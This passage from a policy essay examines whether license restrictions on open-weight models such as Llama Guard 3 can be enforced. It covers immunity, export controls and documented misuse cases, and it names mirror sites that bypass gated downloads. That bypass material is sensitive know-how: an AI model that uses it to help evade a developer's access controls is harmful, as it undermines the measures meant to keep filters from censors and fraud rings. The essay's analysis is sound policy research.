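If the ministry runs the model itself, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act could block a suit by Meta, because it shields foreign states from most lawsuits in American courts. The act makes an exception for commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. Meta would argue that taking a software license is commercial activity because any business does it. The ministry would argue that the dispute is about policing, which courts treat as a sovereign function, and that the policing took place in its own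 country.

Meta would have one more argument if an official had clicked "I Accept" in the ministry's name. California law governs the license, and American courts have sometimes treated a foreign state's agreement to American law as a waiver of its immunity. The ministry could avoid this argument by getting its copy from a middleman.

Even if Meta won, it might not be able to collect. A foreign state's property has separate protection, so Meta could generally seize only assets in the United States that the state uses for business there. A court in the ministry's own country is unlikely to enforce an American judgment against its government's censorship. Meta would do better to pursue the private contractor, especially if it has American customers or a bank account in a friendly country.

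Meta would have trouble proving a breach by either defendant, because it cannot see what anyone does with a downloaded model. A court can order a party to hand over its records, but a ministry is likely to claim that they are state secrets.

A criminal group has no immunity, and Meta could sue it without knowing its members' names. Meta could then ask the court to order Hugging Face or an internet provider to disclose who held an account. If the group gave a false name or got the file from a third party, those records would not identify its members. The maker of Cobalt Strike, a program for testing network defenses that criminals pirate, could at least rely on the copyright in ordinary software when it went to court.

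### Suits so far, and why companies comply anyway

As of late 2026, no model developer appears to have sued over a forbidden use of downloaded weights. Henderson and Lemley found the same a year earlier, and the only enforcement they could point to was account suspensions on hosted services. No suit has come to light over the Chinese military chatbot ChatBIT, for example.

The closest thing to legal enforcement is a notice that Meta's legal representative reportedly served on a small project that works with models on users' own hardware. The source is *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*, a page on a site that covers AI tools. The notice is not a lawsuit, and the full claims are not public, but the page suggests that the dispute concerns Llama weights.

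Other disputes are about credit. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, an online guide, describes how Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a feature on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 without attribution. The guide lists no lawsuit as of March 2026, although Anysphere was worth $29.3 billion and would have been easy to find and collect damages from.

The reason for this silence is unclear. Developers may discover few breaches, or they may settle them quietly. They may also be afraid of losing. A ruling that copyright does not protect model weights would immediately weaken every similar license, so a developer with a moderately good case might prefer to leave the question open.

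The licenses can still influence law-abiding companies in the meantime, partly because of the legal risk, as Klyman notes. A company's lawyer has reason to be cautious even without being sure that Meta would win, because a lawsuit would be expensive and a customer might ask about the license.

In the earlier example of the deterrence test, the company faced a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million through a court award and lost customers. Suppose the award made up $400,000 of that and now drops to zero because the terms are unenforceable. With the $2,000 cost of getting access, the expected cost is still $2,000 + 0.1 × $600,000 = $62,000. That is more than the $50,000 the company would gain, so it still complies. These numbers are also invented, and a company whose customers did not care would not be deterred. The ministry's calculation does not change, because it never expected to pay an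 award.

Terms can also set norms. McDuff and colleagues see a consensus forming among developers about which behavioral-use clauses are needed. An engineer who objects to a project can then point to a written rule. There is some evidence that terms work without legal force. Newman and Sawicki cite research on consumer contracts in which terms could still deter people after the law had made them void. Such terms may deter careful researchers too.

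Developers have their own reasons to write terms they may never enforce. Klyman found that developers of downloadable models ban an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. The lists vary so much in length that this difference may mean little, but one of Klyman's explanations is that a ban is less of a burden when nobody expects the developer to police it. Meta's Llama licenses also make users responsible for claims that third parties bring against Meta over their use of the model, which can protect Meta in a lawsuit without protecting anyone from a government ministry that misuses the model.

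### What public law adds

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures than companies' terms decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. A statute applies even to people who never agreed to those terms, and it doesn't depend on who owns the weights. But the recent AI safety laws are aimed at much larger models. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require developers to disclose safety risks mainly for models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively.

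Llama Guard 3 falls far below both. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 family on about 15 trillion tokens, so the eight-billion-weight model from which it made the filter took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

The European threshold is about 14 times higher and the Californian one about 140 times higher. Retraining the model as a filter would add comparatively little compute. A law that covered guard models would have to define them by their purpose, since they are too small to meet these thresholds.

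Export controls are the US government's most direct way to keep a tool from a foreign army or ministry. They restrict what Americans may send abroad and what they may share with foreigners in the United States. The main regulations do not apply to software and technology that is already published. Once a developer posts weights for everyone, a foreign army institute on an American blacklist can download them without breaching those regulations, although an American who helped a foreign military-intelligence service use them might still break the law. Unpublished weights have no such exemption. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the most powerful models, except published ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

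A gated model does not clearly belong to either group. The regulations count something as published if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Meta can refuse applicants, and its license terms apply to every later copy, so the government could argue that Llama Guard is not fully published. If that argument succeeded, a developer's private restrictions would, as a side effect, give the government more power over the file.

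Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control when they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where the user still needs something that a supplier can refuse to provide. For the largest models, that could be advanced chips or a hosted service. Guard models have fewer chokepoints because many run on a single graphics card, which a ministry can easily buy. For these models, the best chokepoint is probably the developer's decision whether to publish the weights.

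In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. TechSpot reported that Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The order cut off foreign users faster than any license term on downloaded weights could have, but it also cut off American customers. One of them, the legal software company Legion, sued the government. Legion is based in San Jose but has Canadian developers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*), so blocking only foreign users would still have cut off some of its staff.

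By October 2026, the administration had a broader framework for AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, and Conner could not establish which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other foreign governments. A developer of guard models cannot plan around rules without knowing what they cover.

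Any rule against publishing weights would also face a free-speech objection. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. In the 1990s, a mathematician challenged export rules on encryption software, and a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was speech and that the export licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

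Weights are harder to treat as speech than source code, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another, while nobody reads eight billion numbers for their meaning. The argument that weights are too functional for copyright also makes them look less like speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, when it ruled that a state film censor had to decide quickly and, to stop a film, go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. If the same rules applied to weights, the government would have to show a judge why a particular guard model was too dangerous to publish, which would be difficult while similar models from other countries were free to download.

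## Known breaches by militaries, security services and criminals

Researchers linked to China's army adapted a Llama model for military work, which Meta forbids, and described the result in an academic paper. A surveillance contractor, ransomware gangs and the owners of pornographic websites have also used software in ways its developers' terms forbid. Meta could do almost nothing about the breaches of its license. Enforcement worked best when the misuse left traces online and broke a law that didn't depend on a license.

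### ChatBIT

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 1, 2024) reports that six Chinese researchers built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Some worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body, and others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. They took a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and give commanders reliable information for decisions in the field.

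Accounts are unclear about which version of Llama they used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) also names Llama 2, but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama and gives that model's training set size, one trillion tokens. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, names Llama 2 without discussing the discrepancy. The version could matter in a lawsuit, because Meta offered the first Llama only for noncommercial research and Llama 2 under a broader license.

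Reuters reported that ChatBIT had beaten some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, identifies the competitor as Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that academics had built, like ChatBIT, from a 13-billion-weight Llama. The 90 percent figure is a claim about Vicuna's general ability, but ChatBIT was compared with it on military questions. So the army's researchers had shown only that a Llama model trained on military dialogue answered military questions better than one trained on ordinary conversation.

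Even that result rests partly on two scores, BLEU and ROUGE, that mostly measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Training on military text would tend to raise these scores even if the model reasoned no better. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory in one of the paper's examples, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered wrongly.

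Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. Her comparison mixes two stages of training. Models learn general language skills from the trillions of tokens, and Meta had already completed that stage. Adapting a trained model takes far less data. The Taiwanese telecom researchers, for example, improved Llama Guard 3 with about 16,000 prompts. The small dataset is a good reason to doubt that ChatBIT was a major military advance, but it also suggests that the researchers had to add little to Meta's model.

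Nobody outside the project seems to know whether the army has used ChatBIT. The paper did not specify whether the model had entered service, though the researchers planned to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions later. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities, and China's Defense Ministry, the researchers and their institutions did not reply to its questions. Even if ChatBIT never left the laboratory, that would make little difference to the breach, because Meta's ban covers military use in general and has no exception for research.

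Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by China's army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also said it took measures to prevent misuse, but it could not retrieve or disable the weights.

### Arms makers and police

Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker that the US government links to China's army. The paper describes using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming radar from aircraft. According to Cheung, adding Llama raised the system's reward score by about 25 to 31 percent in one simulation. The score counts points that the researchers' own simulation awards for good decisions, so it doesn't establish how well the system would work against real radar. Cheung also describes researchers under Norinco, a Chinese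 arms maker under US sanctions, who explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises.

Chinese police researchers were also interested in Llama, and a June 2024 paper described using it to process large amounts of data and improve police decisions. Cheung lists tasks such as summarizing incident reports, classifying events and drawing on social media posts and surveillance transcripts, and reports that police in Yueqing, in Zhejiang province, were studying these methods. Of the uses in the Chinese papers, this is the closest to a guard model's work, since a program that sorts posts by subject for the police could also sort them for a censor. It is also the hardest to call a breach, because Meta's clauses on private information, unlike its ban on military use, depend on local law, which usually lets the police collect such information.

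These papers openly identify the source of their models. In terms of the deterrence test, the researchers accepted that discovery was almost certain (p close to 1), so they must have expected the penalty S to be close to zero. They appear to have been right, since no lawsuit has come to light. Cheung calls the license restrictions "paper tigers", which is fair for these institutes. The papers don't show how many other users the license deterred, because a company that drops a military project after reading Meta's terms has no reason to publish about it.

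### Peer Review

A few months after the Reuters report, a Llama model turned up in a tool for monitoring protests abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity the company named "Peer Review". The users wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland Chinese business hours, and OpenAI concluded that they were probably based in China.

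Some users had ChatGPT write what looked like sales pitches for a product called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The product would collect posts and comments from sites such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit, and look for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who were monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify the descriptions, and someone selling a surveillance product has reason to exaggerate its success.

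Another account in the group asked ChatGPT to debug and change code that seemed to run the tool. The most common model in the code was the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, run through Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. Meta made Llama Guard 3 from the same model and released it under the same license. OpenAI found no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and it could not see whether anyone had used the code.

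The sales pitches suggest that the users worked for a private contractor rather than a government office. So does an apparent end-of-year performance review, written with ChatGPT, in which one user claimed to have produced phishing emails for unnamed clients in China. A contractor would be easier to sue than a ministry, but in its account OpenAI names only the product, not the company behind it.

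OpenAI banned the accounts under its rules, which forbid communications surveillance and the unauthorized monitoring of individuals, including on behalf of governments that suppress personal freedoms. The users lost OpenAI's help with proofreading and programming, but the ban had no effect on their copy of Llama. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told the New York Times that the company had not uncovered an AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind before (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*). Meta did not confirm that its model was involved, according to a Bloomberg report cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*.

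OpenAI has a commercial interest in this story. It competes with Meta, and it argues in the same report that AI companies have a "unique vantage point" on misuse because people bring them many different tasks. It also did not publish the code, so outsiders have to trust its interpretation. Still, OpenAI is specific about the model and frank about what it could not see, and it is hard to see how else the tool would have become public.

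OpenAI said that judging the operation's effect would require help from others, including the operators of any open-source models involved. But when someone runs Llama on a private computer, the operator is the person under investigation, and Meta would have no logs to share.

### How the breaches came to light

As far as the public record shows, Meta did not discover ChatBIT or the protest-monitoring tool itself. It learned of ChatBIT because military researchers published their work, and of the monitoring tool because someone pasted code into a competitor's chatbot. Neither kind of exposure is dependable, because an army can keep its papers secret and a programmer can debug code with a downloaded model. The user who debugged the protest-monitoring code also referred to Alibaba's Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model, and so already knew of alternatives.

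Undetected use leaves no public record, so the number of known breaches is a poor guide to the total. The two known cases could be the only two, or they could be 1 percent of 200, and nothing in either account indicates which.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Cheung writes for *China Brief*, and American AI companies and Western reporters watch China closely. Meta's terms forbid military use by Brazil's army as well, but far fewer people search Brazilian journals for the word "Llama", and an editor might not consider a breach there newsworthy. The cases show that Chinese military institutes ignored the license, but they are no evidence that they do so more often than others.

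A further limit is that Llama is a general model, not a safety tool, and none of the cases described here involves a released guard model. Whoever wrote the protest-monitoring code chose Llama 3.1 even though Meta had released a guard model made from it. The tool may have needed to write reports as well as sort posts, which a guard model cannot do. Its developers may also have found that a general model follows custom rules better, as Majumdar and colleagues found with Bluesky posts. If other security services make the same choice, stricter terms on Llama Guard would hardly affect them. But a guard model on a ministry's closed network would be harder to discover than a chatbot whose creators publish papers about it, so the absence of guard models from these cases is only weak evidence that nobody misuses them.

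### Cobalt Strike

There is much more evidence about criminals' use of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing computer networks. Security teams use it to imitate an intruder who has already broken in and see whether the defenders notice. It is not an AI safety tool, but its developer has a similar problem, because the program's ability to behave like a real attacker makes it useful to both security teams and criminals.

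Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, restricts it more tightly than Meta restricts Llama. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), Fortra vets its buyers and requires them to comply with usage restrictions and export controls. Criminals avoided the vetting by stealing older versions and cracking them to run without a valid license.

Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, then used the cracked copies widely. Microsoft linked the types of ransomware involved to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in more than 19 countries. Attackers also used cracked copies against the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's public health service. Microsoft also observed groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies. All these groups obtained the program, even though vetting may have kept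 them from buying it.

On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare companies share security warnings, permission to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. According to SecurityWeek's *Technical, Legal Action Taken to Prevent Abuse of Cobalt Strike, Microsoft Software*, their complaint listed 16 unnamed defendants and tied them to ransomware groups such as Conti and LockBit. Not knowing the defendants' names mattered little, because the plaintiffs mainly wanted to shut down the servers. The order let them notify internet providers and national computer emergency teams, which helped take the servers offline, cutting the criminals off from the computers they had infected.

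Fortra had two advantages that Meta lacks. Human programmers wrote Cobalt Strike, so Fortra's copyright claims did not face the doubts about whether copyright protects model weights. A cracked copy is also unlawful however it is used, so Fortra could act against the copy itself. Anyone who accepts Meta's terms may download Llama lawfully, and Meta would have to prove what the user did with it afterward.

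Misuse of Cobalt Strike was also visible from outside, because an attacker has to control the victim's computer over the internet and investigators can search for the servers that do this. Those servers depend on hosting companies, and often on domain name providers, that can respond to a court order. Llama Guard needs no contact with an outside server when a ministry runs it on its own machines to filter posts, or when a fraud ring tests its messages on a private copy before sending them.

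Finally, Fortra had allies, because ransomware is a crime almost everywhere and hospitals, software companies and police forces all wanted to stop it. In July 2024, Fortra took part in Operation Morpheus, a campaign led by Britain's National Crime Agency with support from police in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States. A developer who complained that a government was censoring its citizens could not expect help from that government's police.

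### The fall in cracked copies

The campaign seems to have had a large effect. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorized copies observed in use fell by 80 percent over two years, and that the partners seized more than 200 malicious domains. In Operation Morpheus, investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. The average time from detecting a copy to taking it down fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In Yahoo Finance's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025), Fortra attributed much of that speed to automated detection and takedown notices. Fortra has had to keep sending notices since the lawsuit.

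The 80 percent figure comes from the company whose product is at issue. It counts only the copies that investigators could see, so the count would also fall if criminals got better at hiding their servers. Other companies' data are less clear. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* still ranks Cobalt Strike first among attack-testing tools found on malicious servers in 2025. Its share of those servers fell, but part of the fall may come from Recorded Future widening its detection and counting more of the other tools. Cobalt Strike could also have lost most of its illegal users and still ranked first if it began with a large enough lead.

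By the following year, Cobalt Strike had lost first place on Spamhaus' list of servers used to control infected computers. *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reports that a program called Sliver, up 58 percent, had overtaken it. Sliver does a similar job but is free and open source, so nobody has to steal or crack it. Some criminals may have switched because Fortra's campaign made cracked copies of Cobalt Strike troublesome to use, though Sliver could also have grown for other reasons. The total number of control servers Spamhaus observed fell by 30 percent to 14,952 in the same period, so criminals did not simply exchange one tool for another.

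In the deterrence test, the takedowns raised C, the cost of getting around the restriction, because criminals had to keep replacing servers. Sliver lowered V, Cobalt Strike's advantage over the best substitute. Both changes reduce the use of cracked Cobalt Strike, but Fortra caused only the first, and neither necessarily prevents an attack. If a developer of guard models achieved the same 80 percent reduction, it would need to find out how many of the missing users had switched to Qwen3Guard.

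### San Francisco's suit over altered image models

Governments can also act against misuse without relying on a developer's license. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 popular websites that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes without their consent. Some accepted pictures of children. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), people had retrained open-source image models on pornography and child abuse material to produce such fakes, and the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

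The licenses of the underlying models probably forbade this already. Henderson and Lemley write that image models such as Stable Diffusion almost always come with terms that prohibit such pictures, and they call these violations perfect test cases for enforcement. No developer had brought such a case. Chiu's suit relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, and on California's unfair competition law, so it avoided the disputes over who owns a model's weights and who has agreed to its license.

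In the first judgment, in May 2025, Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and to never operate such sites again. By then, ten sites were offline or unavailable in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), partly because some domain name registrars had cooperated. As with Cobalt Strike, businesses that the misusers depended on could cut them off.

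By February 2026, when Mantzarlis interviewed Chiu for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), the number of closed sites had risen only to 11, and Chiu could vouch for the closures only in California. Two defendants had settled. The city expected to win by default against at least three others and was still trying to deliver court papers to one more. The suit targets the sites, not the models, so a new operator can download an altered model and open another site.

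Chiu has since turned to larger companies that help such services reach customers. Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, reports that Apple and Google received cease-and-desist letters in July 2026 about 13 apps in their stores. This approach works against businesses that have to advertise, take payments and stay easy to find, but a ministry's filter needs no app store or domain name.

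## Gated downloads and what happens after the first copy

A ministry that wants to filter posts with Llama Guard 3 first needs the weights, and a gated download gives Meta one chance to refuse. But the gate covers only the page where Meta posted the model. Other people have posted copies elsewhere, apparently with no approval step, and Meta's license allows this.

### How a gate works

Developers on Hugging Face can gate their own models, so that visitors have to log in and agree to share their username and email address before they can download the model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, developers can also ask for details such as the applicant's company, country or intended use, and add checkboxes, for example to promise not to use the model commercially. Only individuals can apply, so if ten engineers at one company want the model, each has to fill out the form or get a copy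 from a colleague who has.

By default, anyone who shares the required details gets the files immediately, so the developer gets a list of downloaders but turns nobody away. A developer who wants to choose among applicants has to switch to manual approval, and each request then waits until the developer accepts or rejects it. Developers can still automate acceptance by writing a program that applies their own rules. They can also screen people elsewhere first. When Meta first released Llama 2, it had applicants request access on its own website, and at least one seller uses the same mechanism to release a model once the customer has paid.

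Hugging Face leaves the decision to the developer. In a thread on its forum titled *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, an applicant had obtained the model through Meta's website but could not get it on Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta's employees decide and Hugging Face does not intervene. If so, Meta had made two different decisions about the same person.

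A rejected applicant cannot request the model again from the same account. The developer may give a reason of up to 200 characters; otherwise, the applicant sees only a standard message. Paying organizations can also put a whole collection of models behind one gate. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the same ban on repeat requests for these collections, so a single rejection can block that account from every model in the collection.

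Developers can also withdraw access from someone they have approved, at any time and without notice. This prevents further downloads from that page but does not affect files the person has already saved.

### What the developer learns about an applicant

For each applicant, the developer can download a record of the account name, the full name on the account, the email address, the time of the request and the decision. This is good evidence that someone with access to that email address accepted the terms at that time, which would help Meta in a contract suit.

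The form for requesting a gated download is weak evidence of who the applicant was. It can collect text, dates, menu choices and ticked boxes, but not a passport or a company record, so a security officer can apply as a student with a personal email address. Applicants choose their country from a list. Hugging Face offers one check of location, for models whose license forbids distribution in the European Union. It blocks visitors whose internet address appears to be in an EU country, but they can get around this by routing their connection through a server elsewhere.

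A developer could demand documents on its own website before approving anyone on Hugging Face. It would then need staff to check them in dozens of languages, for a free product, and a careful forger or a respectable middleman would still get through. Even a perfect identity check would establish only who received the file. An honest engineer at a real company can download Llama Guard to protect a chatbot and later change jobs, or the company can win a government contract. The developer's record would not show either change.

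### Llama Guard 3 beyond Meta's page

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and Meta lost control of them. That leak is now mainly of historical interest, because Meta's license for Llama Guard 3 lets users pass the model on with its terms attached and does not require them to gate access to their copies.

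Several people and organizations have posted copies:

| Where the copy is | What it contains | Approval step | Meta's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's page on Hugging Face | Full model | Yes | Shown before download |
| ModelScope | Full model | None in a user's instructions | Not mentioned in those instructions |
| PaddleNLP | Full model | None on the download page | License and acceptable-use policy among the files |
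| TensorBlock's page on Hugging Face | 12 compressed versions | None in the download instructions | Not in the model description |
| project-free-llama's page on Hugging Face | Smaller version, Llama Guard 3-1B | None in the instructions | Not in the model description |

ModelScope is a Chinese model-sharing site that Alibaba started. *Llama-Guard-3-8B NPU 适配验证*, by ggg_0963, a user of the Chinese code-sharing site GitCode, describes downloading Llama Guard 3 from ModelScope with a single command and running it on an Ascend 910B2, a Huawei AI chip. The user tested the model on four simple prompts and on 1,172 science questions from the ARC-Challenge test. It answered 24.0 percent of the science questions correctly on the Huawei chip, compared with 24.6 percent on a graphics card.

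Most ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so both scores are about what guessing would give. That is unsurprising for a model that Meta trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The user did not test it on filtering. The comparison does suggest that the model behaves much the same on the Huawei chip as on a graphics card. The chip processed the questions in 183 seconds, more than six a second. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese ministry could apparently run this model on a Chinese chip, using weights downloaded from a Chinese website.

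ModelScope is an ordinary commercial channel. Huawei Cloud's *场景介绍*, which lists the models that the company's AI platform supports, links to Meta's own pages for two Llama 3.1 models but to ModelScope for two others, the general-purpose Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Customers who follow the ModelScope links do not go through Meta's form.

The copy for PaddleNLP, a language-processing library from Baidu, comes closest to what Meta's license requires. PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B Files* provides the weights in four files totaling about 15 gigabytes, along with Meta's license and acceptable-use policy. Anyone who downloads the whole set receives the terms, but nobody has to accept them or give a name first.

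TensorBlock's *meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B* offers compressed versions of 3.2 to 8.5 gigabytes, which store each weight with less precision and give somewhat worse answers. TensorBlock recommends a 4.9-gigabyte version as a good balance. It is less than a third of the original's size and small enough for many laptops. TensorBlock's description reproduces Meta's 14 forbidden categories, because the model needs them as input, but leaves out Meta's list of forbidden uses. Hugging Face's page lists 15 such compressed releases of Llama Guard 3.

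The account project-free-llama, whose name suggests an objection to Meta's restrictions, has its own *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page. It copied Meta's description so literally that the instructions still begin with "Once you have access to the model weights" and the example code points to Meta's own page. Meta made this version small enough for mobile devices. In Meta's tests on English text, it scored an F1 of 0.90 and wrongly flagged 9 percent of harmless texts, while the larger model scored 0.94 and wrongly flagged 4 percent.

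Few people seem to use these two copies. Hugging Face counted 38 downloads of TensorBlock's copy in a month and 74 of project-free-llama's. These counts are weak evidence about misuse, since a ministry needs to download a model only once. Someone who just wants to try the filter doesn't need the weights, because the internet company Cloudflare hosts Meta's Llama Guard 3 with a test page that requires no login.

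### Where refused applicants go

People who are refused a gated download soon hear about copies. In *中国区的账号, 都会被拒绝?*, HLearning asked other Hugging Face users whether accounts in China are always rejected. Several replied that they had been refused too. One user offered copies from their own pages, and another suggested a way to reapply, which at least one person could not get to work. A few complaints don't prove that a developer refuses everyone in China, and some of those applicants presumably had lawful plans. But other users treated a refusal as a minor practical problem.

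Applicants who never get an answer receive similar advice. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had been waiting a while for access to several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. The suggested workaround was to find an ungated copy, such as those from Unsloth, a company that makes software for retraining models.

Free copies change the result of the deterrence test for the ministry in the earlier example. The ministry was deterred because its expected cost was $10,000, half of it the middleman's fee, and the model was worth only $8,000 more than the best substitute. If it can download a free copy, C falls almost to zero and its expected cost falls to about $5,000, so it takes the model. These numbers are also invented, but in general a gate can add no more to C than the cost of the cheapest way around it. Getting around the gate on Llama Guard 3 takes a short search and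 a download.

The copies probably also lower p. A ministry that applied to Meta would leave an email address and the time of its request in Meta's records, while any record of a download from ModelScope would be held by a Chinese company.

### How often applications drop a model's terms

A person who gets a model secondhand may also find a different license on it, or none. This is license drift, the loss or replacement of license terms as people copy a model, adapt it or build it into other software.

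Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licenses from models to the software that uses them. They collected the license labels of about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, chose the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that named them. Because a name might appear only in a comment, they analyzed each program's structure and checked it against 11,000 known ways of loading a model. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models. They then scanned each project for license texts and compared these with the model's license.

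Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5 percent) conflicted with the model's license. In 109,214 of these conflicts (84.9 percent), the model had an AI-specific license, a category that includes licenses with use restrictions, and the application had a permissive license such as MIT. Only 0.4 percent of the projects that used a model with an AI-specific license had one themselves.

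The 35.5 percent depends heavily on one rule. Jewitt and colleagues read AI licenses as requiring an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has another license. Without the 109,214 cases in which a permissive license replaced an AI license, the conflict rate would be

(128,568 − 109,214) ÷ 362,424 = 5.3 percent.

They also ran the same links through two older sets of rules, which barely cover use restrictions, and got 1.1 and 3.2 percent. They consider the older rules inadequate for AI, and a checker that doesn't cover bans on military use can't detect when one has been removed.

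But their rule probably counts some projects that broke no license. Suppose a student writes a chat program, publishes it under the MIT license and has it fetch a Llama model from Meta's page when it first starts. The MIT license covers the student's code, and the student has not distributed any weights. Anyone who runs the program still has to pass Meta's gate and accept its terms. The rule would still count the project as a conflict, because its files contain an MIT license and no Llama license. So the 35.5 percent is better evidence of how rarely developers include the model's restrictions in an application's files than of how many people have broken a license.

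### Which way licenses change

Retrained models are a fairer test, because a person who posts one is usually distributing a modified version of the original weights. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) gathered data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and linked each adapted model to the "parent" its uploader had declared. They could compare licenses on 320,065 links, and the license differed in 15 percent of them, or about 48,000.

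So 85 percent of adapted models kept the parent's license label, a far better record than the GitHub figures suggest. But losses can accumulate. If each generation had the same 15 percent chance of a change, and no later model changed back, about 61 percent of models three generations on would still have the original label (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). The 15 percent also includes changes that hardly matter to a misuser, such as a switch from one permissive license to another.

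License changes mostly ran in one direction. For each pair of common licenses, Laufer and colleagues checked whether models more often switched from the first to the second or the other way. They then looked for the ranking of 20 licenses that best fitted those results. If people changed licenses at random, no ranking would fit much more than half of the results, but the best one fitted 132 of 140. Google's Gemma license ranked first, followed by the Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 licenses, meaning that models tended to move away from these licenses. Apache 2.0 ranked much lower.

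When people who adapted Gemma changed its license label, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Gemma's license requires anyone who passes on an adapted model to include Google's agreement. The new label does not cancel Google's terms, because the person who retrained the model had no right to waive them. But the next user may never learn of those terms, since a company that downloads a filter labeled "MIT" has no obvious reason to look up the license of the model it was adapted from.

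Safety tools are a large part of this traffic. According to Laufer and colleagues, the most downloaded model on the site was a filter that detects explicit images.

### Carelessness or intent

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. That may be right, but counting labels cannot show whether a developer rejected Google's terms or never read them. Permissive licenses help separate the two explanations because they require little more than including the license text and existing notices, which hardly anyone has a motive to leave out.

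People leave out license texts and copyright notices anyway. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. For the chains in which all three had a permissive label, it checked the files for a full license text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

| Permissively labeled | Number checked | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
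|---|---|---|---|---|
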